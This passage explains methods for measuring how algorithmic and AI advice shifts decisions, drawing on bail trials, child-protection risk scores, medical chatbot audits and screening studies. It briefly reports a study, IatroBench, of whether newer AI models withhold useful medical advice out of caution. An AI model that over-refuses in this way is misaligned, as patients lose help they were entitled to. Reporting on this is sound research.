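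The auditor must also keep the test constant. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Australian clinical policy, changed some questions after its first release, and its scores can be compared only between versions that use the same scoring. When the developers later converted nine more questions to a different format, they reran all 25 models on them. Rerunning old models is possible only while they remain available.

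If another AI program grades the tool's answers, a change in the grader can look like a change in the tool. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of software that writes medical notes. In that audit, a new instruction to the grader raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Small sets of cases can also leave it unclear whether the rate has shifted. *IatroBench* (2026) compared successive OpenAI models to see whether newer ones were more likely to withhold useful medical advice out of caution. One comparison used a single run of 22 cases, and the paper concludes that its samples were too small to show a trend.

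### Cases that differ in one detail

Auditors can look for differences between groups by writing two versions of a case that differ in only one detail, such as the patient's sex. This can reveal opposite shifts that cancel out in the overall rate.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 6,232 scenarios by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the description more colourful or more anxious. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could stay at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

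The physicians serve as a control, because a rewrite might accidentally change something medically relevant. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy on these cases changed by less than a point, but GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. Accuracy doesn't show whether the models shifted toward more care or less, but they recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. The models are now old, so the method is more useful than the figures.

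The size of an effect can depend heavily on which detail changes. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). That would raise, for example, a 20% share of less urgent answers to about 75%. Real patients often play down their symptoms, but an audit that varied only race and sex would have missed this effect.

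### Audits from outside

Regulators and researchers can test a public chatbot without its developer's help. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority asked four chatbots which parties best matched the views of 1,500 fictitious voters, as reported in Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). Either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025).

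A voter who got one of these answers would have had no reason to find it odd. Even the 56% is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on which fictitious voters the authority created. The stronger evidence is that some parties almost never came first, even when a fictitious voter's views matched theirs exactly.

Systems that adapt to each user are harder to test. Researchers can recruit real users, but then they can study only the kinds of people who volunteer. They can instead create test accounts, often called sock puppets. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes giving each account its own email address, American language and time settings, and an internet connection that appeared to come from the United States. TikTok banned only one account, whose location had shown up wrongly. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization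 Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes letting AI agents run such accounts, so that researchers can change one trait, such as the user's age, and see how the recommendations change.

Most outside tests of medical chatbots use the API, which lets programmers send questions to a model automatically. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, checked whether the API gives the same answers as the product patients use. They sent 50 health questions to two OpenAI models through both the API and ChatGPT. With GPT-5.3, 98% of ChatGPT's answers invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the difference reversed, to 67% for ChatGPT and 99% for the API, so an auditor couldn't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

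The medical content differed much less. The levels of care mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency visit, overlapped almost as much between the API and ChatGPT as between repeated answers from the same one. For a simple question from a new user, the API may therefore be a fair guide to how often ChatGPT recommends care.

Test cases can still give the wrong rate because of how auditors pose them. As noted earlier, multiple-choice questions can change a chatbot's advice, and there is no simple way to correct for this. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 60 cases written in patients' own style. Letting the models answer freely raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for one version of Google's Gemma 3 and lowered it by 10 points for a larger version. Tests can also differ from real conversations in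 the information available to the chatbot. Pu and colleagues tested ChatGPT without memory, earlier conversations or connected medical records, all of which can change the advice a regular user gets.

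## How can the tool be shown to have caused the shift?

After a hospital or court adopts a tool, a rate can rise for unrelated reasons. To measure the tool's effect, researchers have to estimate what the rate would have been without it. Nobody can observe that rate, so they use a stand-in, such as another hospital or a randomly chosen group of cases. The estimate is wrong if, besides lacking the advice, the stand-in differs from the advised cases in any other way that affects the rate.

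### Before and after

Organisations usually change other things too when they adopt a tool. In June 2014 Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime before trial. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) projected the county's earlier trends forward and compared them with what happened. Six months after the launch, courts set money bail in 40% of cases, compared with a projected 51%.

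But the county was also training its court staff in pretrial release, and its leadership changed soon afterwards. Most of the fall in money bail came at a hearing just after arrest, where a magistrate decides without seeing the score. After that hearing, 57% of defendants were in detention, compared with an expected 73%. Judges saw the score only at the next hearing. In domestic violence cases, which go straight to a judge, they set money bail only about 3 percentage points less often than expected. They had used a different risk score before 2014, so even this difference would be the effect of replacing one tool with another.

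For most other cases, Redcross and colleagues could not isolate the score's effect on judges, because the magistrates had changed which defendants reached the judges. Suppose judges see 75 of every 100 defendants and require bail from 45 of them, or 60%. Magistrates then start releasing 15 more defendants, and the judges would have required bail from only three of them. The judges now see 60 defendants and require bail from 42, or 70%. Their rate has risen by ten points, even though they would decide every case as before.

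### Comparing changes at different sites

Difference-in-differences uses sites without the tool to estimate what else was changing. Suppose the rate goes from 30% to 34% at sites that adopt the tool and from 30% to 31% at sites that do not. The estimated effect is

(34 − 30) − (31 − 30) = 3 percentage points

This estimate is right only if both groups would have risen by the same amount without the tool, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two groups' rates changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the adopting sites were already rising one point a year faster, the effect is probably nearer 2 points. Similar past trends support the assumption but don't prove it. For example, a hospital might buy a tool to encourage testing after a year of unusually little testing, and its rate might have recovered without the tool.

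The estimate also depends on how researchers define "the same amount" when the groups start at different levels. If the comparison sites go from 10% to 11%, their rate has risen by one percentage point, or by a tenth. If the adopting sites go from 30% to 34%, their expected rate without the tool would be 31% using the one-point rise and 33% using the one-tenth rise. The tool's estimated effect would then be either 3 points or 1. It is safer to choose comparison sites with similar starting rates.

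Having many patients doesn't make up for having few sites. Suppose each site's yearly rate fluctuates for local reasons with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one site on each side, the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 3 points, as large as the effect. With 25 sites on each side, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

Introducing the tool at different times in different places makes it less likely that some other event explains the result, since that event would have to follow the same timetable. England's hospitals got the heart-scan software this way. But staggered introduction can distort the estimate if the tool's effect grows over time. Suppose the tool raises hospital A's rate by 3 points in its first year and 2 more in its second. Hospital B adopts it a year later, and its rate also rises by 3 points. An analyst who uses A as the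 comparison for B that year will calculate an effect of 3 − 2 = 1 point. Comparing B only with hospitals that have not yet adopted the tool avoids this error.

Another check is to look at an outcome that the tool should not affect, as the *JAMA* study of WISeR did. A good comparison outcome responds to the same outside influences as the main one. For example, the number of broken arms would be a poor check on antibiotic prescribing because a bad flu season would change only the prescribing.

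Sometimes a natural experiment provides the comparison, because access to the advice varies for reasons unrelated to the cases. In a large county in the western United States, child-protection teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but, because of a technical constraint, not in their afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used about 130,000 records to compare the two. With the score available, teams chose to investigate fewer low-risk reports, but there was no such effect for high-risk reports. The difference faded over time, possibly because workers lost interest in the score or because what they learned in the morning began to influence their afternoon decisions.

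### Cut-offs and dates

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. Suppose software scores patients from 0 to 100 and recommends a scan at 60 or more. Doctors scan 31% of patients who score 59 and 38% of patients who score 60. Elsewhere on the scale, the scanning rate rises by about one percentage point with each additional point of score, so the recommendation probably accounts for the other six percentage points of the difference. If *r*(*x*) is the rate at score *x* and *c* is the cut-off, the effect is the limit of *r*(*x*) as *x* approaches *c* from above, minus the limit from below.

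Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off isolates the tool's effect only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody can push a case across it. If the cut-off for a scan is 60 points, a nurse who wants one for a patient with 59 might record one more symptom. Researchers look for signs of this, such as far more patients at 60 than at 59.

A large jump at the cut-off can occur even if the overall rate has not changed. Suppose doctors scanned 35% of patients on both sides of the cut-off before the software arrived. Afterwards they scan 38% of those just above it, because the software recommends a scan, and 32% of those just below, because the lack of a recommendation reassures them. The jump is 6 points, but if the two groups are equally large, doctors still scan 35% of patients overall. The method compares advice to act with advice not to act, but measuring a change in the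 overall rate requires comparing decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it.

Using a date as the cut-off comes closer to answering that question, as in Hausman's study of the immigration tool. Naufal compared defendants booked just before and just after Travis County, Texas, adopted a risk score. Release without money bail rose and pretrial detention fell, apparently because of changes for poor defendants. A short window around the date makes other changes less likely to affect the estimate, but it may leave too few cases to detect a small shift. The method can also miss an effect that builds slowly as people get used to the tool.

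If something besides the advice has always changed at a cut-off, researchers can subtract the jump before a new rule from the jump after it, as Albright did in Kentucky. This assumes that the other differences at the cut-off have the same effect in both periods, which would be false if, for instance, officers began scoring defendants more carefully once the score carried a recommendation.

### A randomised trial in child protection

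Random assignment avoids most of these assumptions because it doesn't depend on anything about the case. Grimon and Mills used it in *Better Together?* (2026) to test a risk score in one of Colorado's largest counties. After someone reports possible abuse or neglect there, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator.

The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The predicted risk was under 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves. It did not take the new allegation into account.

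The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Workers could see the score of every child in randomly chosen households, but no scores for the other households. A family reported again stayed in its original group. Tossing a coin for each report would have mixed the groups, because workers would have had a 75% chance of seeing a family's scores at least once if it was reported twice. Workers did not have to use the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

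Teams investigated about 30% of reports, and access to the score did not change that rate or make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. Even so, children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by an amount that would arise by chance just under 5% of the time. The evidence that the children were safer is good but not overwhelming.

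Grimon and Mills conclude that the workers chose better which families to investigate. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Among those they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% of children, compared with 6% without the score. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, leaving workers more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. They can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to think about the history.

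A technical problem provided an accidental check. Workers tried but failed to see the score for 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, and those children fared about as well as those in the other group. The paper also corrects an earlier draft, which reported that access to the score slightly weakened the link between high scores and investigation. That result came from including 544 children whose cases went to an overflow meeting where workers never consulted the tool.

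Anyone who monitored only the overall investigation rate, which did not change, would have concluded that the tool did nothing. The tool may also have reduced a racial disparity. Without the score, workers investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children. This gap disappeared when workers saw the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

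A trial inside one agency can also make the overall rate appear to change when it has not. Suppose an agency has enough staff to investigate only 30% of reports, and half of the families get a score. If the score leads workers to investigate 33% of those families, they will have time for only 27% of the others. The trial will show an effect of 6 percentage points, although the agency investigates as many families as before. Grimon and Mills looked for signs that scored families were taking resources from the rest and found none, though their estimates were imprecise.

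A similar tool can have a different effect elsewhere. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Later maltreatment reports fell. The larger effect at the top of the scale fits the transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle.

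### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the same pretrial score as Mecklenburg County, but in a randomized trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official at a defendant's first hearing received the score and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The prosecutor and defence lawyer saw them too, so the trial measured the effect of all three having the score.

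*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest publication, uses interim data from around 40% of the cases in the trial. As noted earlier, the score did not reduce wrong decisions. The counts in the preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also show what happened to the rate. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every defendant, including those whose recommendation the judge never saw.

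| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The score changed decisions in both directions. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases after seeing the score and 43% without it. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, the judge required bail in 11% of cases after seeing the score and 15% without it. These changes largely cancelled out, and the overall rate rose by 0.4 percentage points. The standard error was about 2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 4.3. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, found tentative signs of another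 offsetting pattern, with more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary for the county by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), reported the final results before the journal article came out. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when officials had the score. Most of the others got bail of $500 or less. Yet defendants spent as long in jail before trial with the score as without it, and 28% committed new crimes with the score, compared with 27% without it.

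Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The score was poor at separating risky defendants from others, and bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of people. Either would prevent even a clear change in decisions from improving outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that researchers still know little about how judges differ in their responses to such scores, and the interim data come from a single judge. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a further randomised trial of the same instrument in Utah.

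### A standing holdout

A trial measures the effect of one version of a tool during one period. An organisation can keep measuring the effect by permanently withholding the advice from a small, randomly chosen share of cases, called a holdout.

Take a service with 100,000 cases a year and a base rate of 30%. If it withholds the advice in 5% of cases, it can compare 5,000 cases without advice with 95,000 that have it. The standard error of the difference is

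√(0.30 × 0.70 × (1/5,000 + 1/95,000)) ≈ 0.0067

or 0.67 percentage points. A 3-point shift is about 4.5 times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A holdout of 1% would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the same shift would only just stand out.

Most single hospitals are too small for this. A hospital with 3,600 cases a year would have 180 in a 5% holdout, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. About 28 such hospitals would have to pool their data to match the larger service.

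The calculation also assumes that the service randomises individual cases. If it withholds the advice from particular doctors instead, each doctor's habits affect many cases at once. For *m* cases per doctor and a correlation *ρ* between decisions by the same doctor, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With 100 cases per doctor and a correlation of just 0.02, the standard error rises from 0.67 to about 1.15 points.

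A holdout can detect the shift with far fewer people if it is limited to borderline cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the adviser raised the intervention rate among 20,000 borderline cases from 50% to 65% and changed nothing else. Withholding advice from 5% of those borderline cases would involve only 1,000 people, and the 15-point difference between them and the rest would be more than nine standard errors. The service would need a way to identify borderline cases that the tool doesn't influence, such as criteria set by a panel before launch.

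### When people have learned from the tool

In a holdout, people who use the tool every day also decide the cases without advice. If the advice has shifted those decisions in the same direction, the comparison will understate the tool's effect. Suppose the advice raises the rate from 30% to 33%, and doctors carry a third of that change over to the unadvised cases. The holdout's rate will be 31%, and the measured effect will be 2 points. If they carry over all of it, the measured effect will be zero, even though the tool has raised the rate by 3 points in both groups of cases.

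The comparison can also overstate the shift. Doctors who have come to rely on the software's prompts may order fewer tests without it than they did before they had it. If the holdout's rate drops to 29%, the comparison will show a shift of 4 points.

If software normally shows an alert only for risky patients, a doctor who sees no alert for a patient in the holdout will assume that the patient is safe. The screen should therefore show that no advice is available, as it did in Colorado, where workers knew that the trial hid some scores at random.

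Assigning whole teams or hospitals to work without the tool limits this kind of spillover, but it also makes the standard error larger. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit it in Dane County by studying only first arrests. A service can also start its holdout on the day of the launch and compare the holdout's first months with its later ones. If the unadvised rate gradually moved towards the advised rate, that would suggest learning, although this comparison has the same weaknesses as any before-and-after study.

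### Withholding advice that may help

People often believe advice is helpful before anyone has tested it, which can make withholding it seem wrong. In January 2020, Dane County stopped randomising and began providing the score for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final results appeared four years later and showed no benefit, so the defendants without scores were no worse off on average.

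The Colorado children without scores may well have been worse off. If the estimate is right, they had about 34 more injury admissions per 1,000 children than children with scores. Nobody knew this in advance, and it would still be unknown without the comparison.

Suppose a service with 100,000 cases a year withholds the advice in 5% of them as a holdout. If the advice prevents one serious harm in every 1,000 cases, the holdout would lead to about five such harms a year. If the advice instead causes one serious harm in every 1,000 cases, giving it in every case would cause 100 a year, and the service may never find out. This is a reason to use a holdout while the effect is uncertain, but not to withhold a warning about a severe drug allergy, where the benefit is clear and hardly any doctor would ignore the warning.

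The case for a holdout weakens as evidence of benefit builds up, and the service can then shrink or end the holdout. A major update to the tool reopens the question of whether a holdout is needed, because the evidence is about the old version.

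## How can one tell whether the new rate is better or worse?

A trial or a holdout can show that a tool moved a rate from 30% to 33%, but that change alone doesn't show whether the new rate is better. The old rate may have been wrong because doctors were testing too few people, or the wrong ones. The answer depends on the marginal cases, the ones where the tool changes the decision.

### The yield of the extra tests

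Suppose the intervention is a diagnostic test, and a health service with 100,000 patients a year compares its results before and after adopting a tool:

| | Tests | Conditions found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| With the tool | 33,000 | 3,030 | 9.2% |
| Difference | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

The average yield has fallen only slightly, from 10% to 9.2%. The marginal yield, which is the number of additional conditions found divided by the number of additional tests, is 1%, or 100 more tests for each additional condition. The early American mammography software did even worse, with 157 recalls for each extra cancer.

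Whether a yield of 1% is too low depends on how much worse it is to miss the condition than to do a needless test. By the rule given earlier, a test is worthwhile if the chance of finding something is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.5% and the extra tests are worthwhile on average. If it is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is nearly 5% and they are not. Someone who looked only at the 9.2% average would approve of the extra tests in both cases.

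The estimate is also rough. Even with 100,000 patients in each period, chance alone could easily shift the number of conditions found by 100 or more, so these data are consistent with any marginal yield up to about 6%.

The calculation also assumes that the tool only added tests. Doctors may instead have ordered 5,000 new tests that found 230 conditions and dropped 2,000 old ones that would have found 200. The table would look the same, but the new tests would have a respectable yield of 4.6%, and the problem would be the tests that doctors stopped ordering.

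Extra tests can also harm patients who never used the tool. Sumant Ranji of the University of California, San Francisco, warns that AI might speed up one patient's diagnosis while slowing down everyone else's. If a hospital's scanners are already full, 3,000 extra scans that find a condition 1% of the time will displace 3,000 others. If the displaced scans would have found one 10% of the time, doctors will find 270 fewer conditions, or find them later.

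### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table shows what tests found, but nobody knows what the untested patients had. This is why the study of Medicare's WISeR pilot could not show whether patients had needed the care they went without. Courts have the same problem with the defendants they detain, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as common wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

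Sometimes the outcome becomes known whatever the decision was. For example, a urine culture shows within days if a patient had a bacterial infection, whether or not the doctor has already prescribed antibiotics. More often, analysts have to guess the outcome, and the obvious assumption is that untested patients resemble tested ones with similar records.

That guess can be badly wrong. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would need a stent or bypass. They trained the models only on patients who had undergone an invasive heart test. The models ranked risk fairly well among such patients, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77, but did worse than chance among untested patients, with AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48.

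Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, doctors test only the 100 who have alarming symptoms or blood results, and 30 of them have the disease. Of 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, doctors test 500, mostly because of the ECG, and 100 have it. A model trained on the tested patients would estimate a 30% risk for patients with a normal ECG and 20% for those with an abnormal one. Among the untested patients, the true risks might be 1% and 5%, so the model would rank them in the wrong order.

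Schubert and colleagues had no diagnoses for the untested patients either. Instead, they checked whether these patients died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days. This is an imperfect substitute because some missed heart disease causes no trouble that soon. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still worked among untested patients, with AUCs of about 0.7.

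Another approach is to ask experts what would probably have happened if the decision had been different. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It treats the experts' answers as informed guesses and keeps these patients separate from those whose outcome is certain. But experts may share the habits of the doctors whose decisions they are helping to judge.

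### Strict and lenient judges

Researchers can learn more when decision-makers differ in strictness but receive similar cases. Suppose a court's rota effectively assigns defendants to two judges at random. The strict judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 11 of them miss court or are arrested again. The lenient judge releases 90, and 14 of them do. The ten additional releases lead to three additional cases of misconduct, so the misconduct rate among these marginal defendants is 30%, about twice the rate among defendants the strict judge releases. This calculation works only if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released.

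*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) used differences between judges to measure whether overriding an algorithm improves decisions. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, and they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

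For each judge, the researchers compared the share of defendants released with the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested. They drew a line through the 62 results and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone and so has no missing outcomes. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released everyone below a given score. Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that no judge would look bad just for being lenient.

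About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, overriding raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The paper also estimates that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but this estimate is much less certain, with a plausible range from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The others were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. For example, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people after a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

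These findings depend heavily on the line through the judges' results. Without it, the researchers could only have calculated the two extremes, by assuming that either all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The same data are weak evidence on whether the court detained too many people. Of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, and about 13.2 of those (15.9%) misbehaved. If the court had released all 100, an estimated 14.7 would have misbehaved. Releasing the other 17 would have added only about 1.5 cases of misconduct, a rate of 9%, which suggests that the detained defendants were less risky on average than the released ones. But the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a rate of 20%, and fitting a curve instead of a straight line gives about 2%.

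### Too many tests and too few

A hospital can test too much and too little at the same time. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer found this in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of emergency testing for heart attacks. They trained a model to predict which patients would benefit from testing. Doctors tested many patients the model rated as low risk, and these tests rarely led to useful treatment. The doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

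The doctors might have had information that the model lacked. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who happened to arrive during shifts with more testing to those who arrived during shifts with less. The extra testing did little for patients on average but helped those at high predicted risk.

If a hospital tests too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, a tool that moved tests from the first group to the second could do a lot of good without changing the overall rate. A general cut would take tests away from some patients who need them, and a general increase would add more useless ones.

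### Overdiagnosis

Even a high marginal yield doesn't prove that patients benefit, because it can include overdiagnosis. Unlike a false alarm, overdiagnosis is a correct diagnosis, but of a condition that would never have caused harm if left undiscovered. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* points out that overdiagnosed patients can't benefit from treatment but can suffer its side effects. At the time of diagnosis, doctors can't tell them apart from patients whose disease would have progressed. If 10 of the 30 additional conditions in the table were harmless, all 10 would still count as successes in the yield.

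In South Korea, for example, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012 as cheap ultrasound scans became common, then fell to 63.5 in 2015. The death rate stayed stable over the same years, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. People with high incomes had more screening, diagnoses and complications from surgery, but people with low incomes had higher death rates.

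However, *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that thyroid cancer deaths had been declining since the early 2000s, so early detection may have saved some people. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* found that mortality rose after 2013, and raises the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cancers. But that study followed diagnosed patients. When doctors stop finding harmless cancers, a larger share of the remaining patients will die even if the number of deaths stays the same.

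Screening can save some patients and overdiagnose others, though some doctors reject the idea of overdiagnosis. Grannis (2026), in *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis*, defends screening as life-saving and quotes a colleague who blames the "myth" on people who don't treat breast cancer. The dispute persists partly because treatment hides what would have happened without it, so nobody can point to an individual who was overdiagnosed. For breast cancer, estimates of the overdiagnosed share range from about 10% to more than 50% (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). A hospital whose software finds more cancers therefore needs to know whether fewer patients later develop advanced disease or die.

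### What successful appeals can show

Appeals provide a second opinion on some denials, but patients and doctors choose which ones to contest. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that 11.5% of denials in 2024 were appealed, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. So of every 1,000 denials, 115 led to an appeal and about 93 to a reversal. If every appeal was decided correctly, those 93 denials were wrong. Any number of the 885 that nobody appealed could also have been wrong, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. UnitedHealthcare's 99.7% reversal rate for nursing-facility denials also covers only the denials that were appealed.

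A random sample of denials avoids the bias of looking only at those that were appealed. In HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, reviewers examined such a sample of 250 denials that large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate is far below the reversal rate on appeal, which suggests that people mostly appeal when they have a strong case. But the two rates cover different years and use different standards, and some reversals may happen only because the doctor sends missing paperwork.

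Reversal rates also depend on the appeals process. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, but only 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically checks any denial the insurer upholds, which may make insurers more careful when they reconsider a denial.

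Appeals and samples of denials don't include requests that an insurer approved but should have refused. They also can't be used to tell whether it denies too many borderline requests, since each of those denials is defensible. Comparing denial rates can mislead too. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana only 5.8%, but Humana received 2.2 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members.

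### Groups beneath an unchanged total

A tool can change who gets an intervention without changing how many people do. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found this with Virginia's sentencing score for nonviolent offenders. Judges became more lenient towards offenders with low scores, as intended, but stricter towards offenders with high ones. The overall rate of imprisonment stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended.

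Young defendants tend to get high scores, and their probability of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If a fifth of defendants are young and the overall imprisonment rate is unchanged, the rate rose by 3.2 points for the young and fell by 0.8 points for everyone else. The gap would have grown by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence.

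A fair tool will not necessarily produce equal rates in every group. In the diabetes example, equal screening rates would require lowering the risk threshold for White adults from 1.5% to about 1%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that they would also require raising it to about 2.5% for Asian adults. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a useful test, and a White patient with a 1.2% risk would have a needless one.

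Equal rates appeal to auditors because they are easy to check. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that one can calculate decision rates without knowing anyone's outcome, whereas other measures of fairness require the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues estimated one of those harder measures, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved equally well. Judges who were bad at predicting misconduct widened this gap, while those who were good at it generally narrowed it.

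Comparing people with the same risk can also mislead, because court data record arrests rather than crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will seem riskier than they are.

### Who should set the rate?

Some researchers see differences between decision-makers as waste. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that people in similar situations should not get different decisions depending on who is on duty. The bail study strongly supports this. Its judges released anywhere from just over 70% to more than 95% of defendants, and the strict judges had no less misconduct among the people they released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, cited by Stevenson and Doleac,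 suggests that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

Others reply that some of these apparent mistakes are choices. Virginia's judges, for example, are lenient towards young offenders, following a long tradition of regarding the young as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have counted such leniency as bad prediction and so exaggerated what algorithms could achieve. In the published version of their study (2024), they calculate that strict adherence to the score would have reduced imprisonment but increased sentences for young people. Data cannot settle whether that would be a good trade-off.

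Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give another example, an imaginary city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court. If the city favours the cheapest journeys, 730 more people appear in court, but only about 30% of the rides go to Black residents, who live farther away. If Black residents get half of the rides, 710 more people appear. An algorithm can calculate that an equal split leads to 20 fewer appearances, but someone still has to decide whether the split is worth that loss.

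The first group has the better argument about whom to detain or test, and the second about how many. At a fixed release rate, releasing people who are less likely to misbehave is an improvement unless the judge has some other legitimate aim. The bail study offers much less guidance on what the release rate should be, because it deliberately compares each judge with the algorithm at the same rate and describes the algorithm's own cut-off as its designer's preference.

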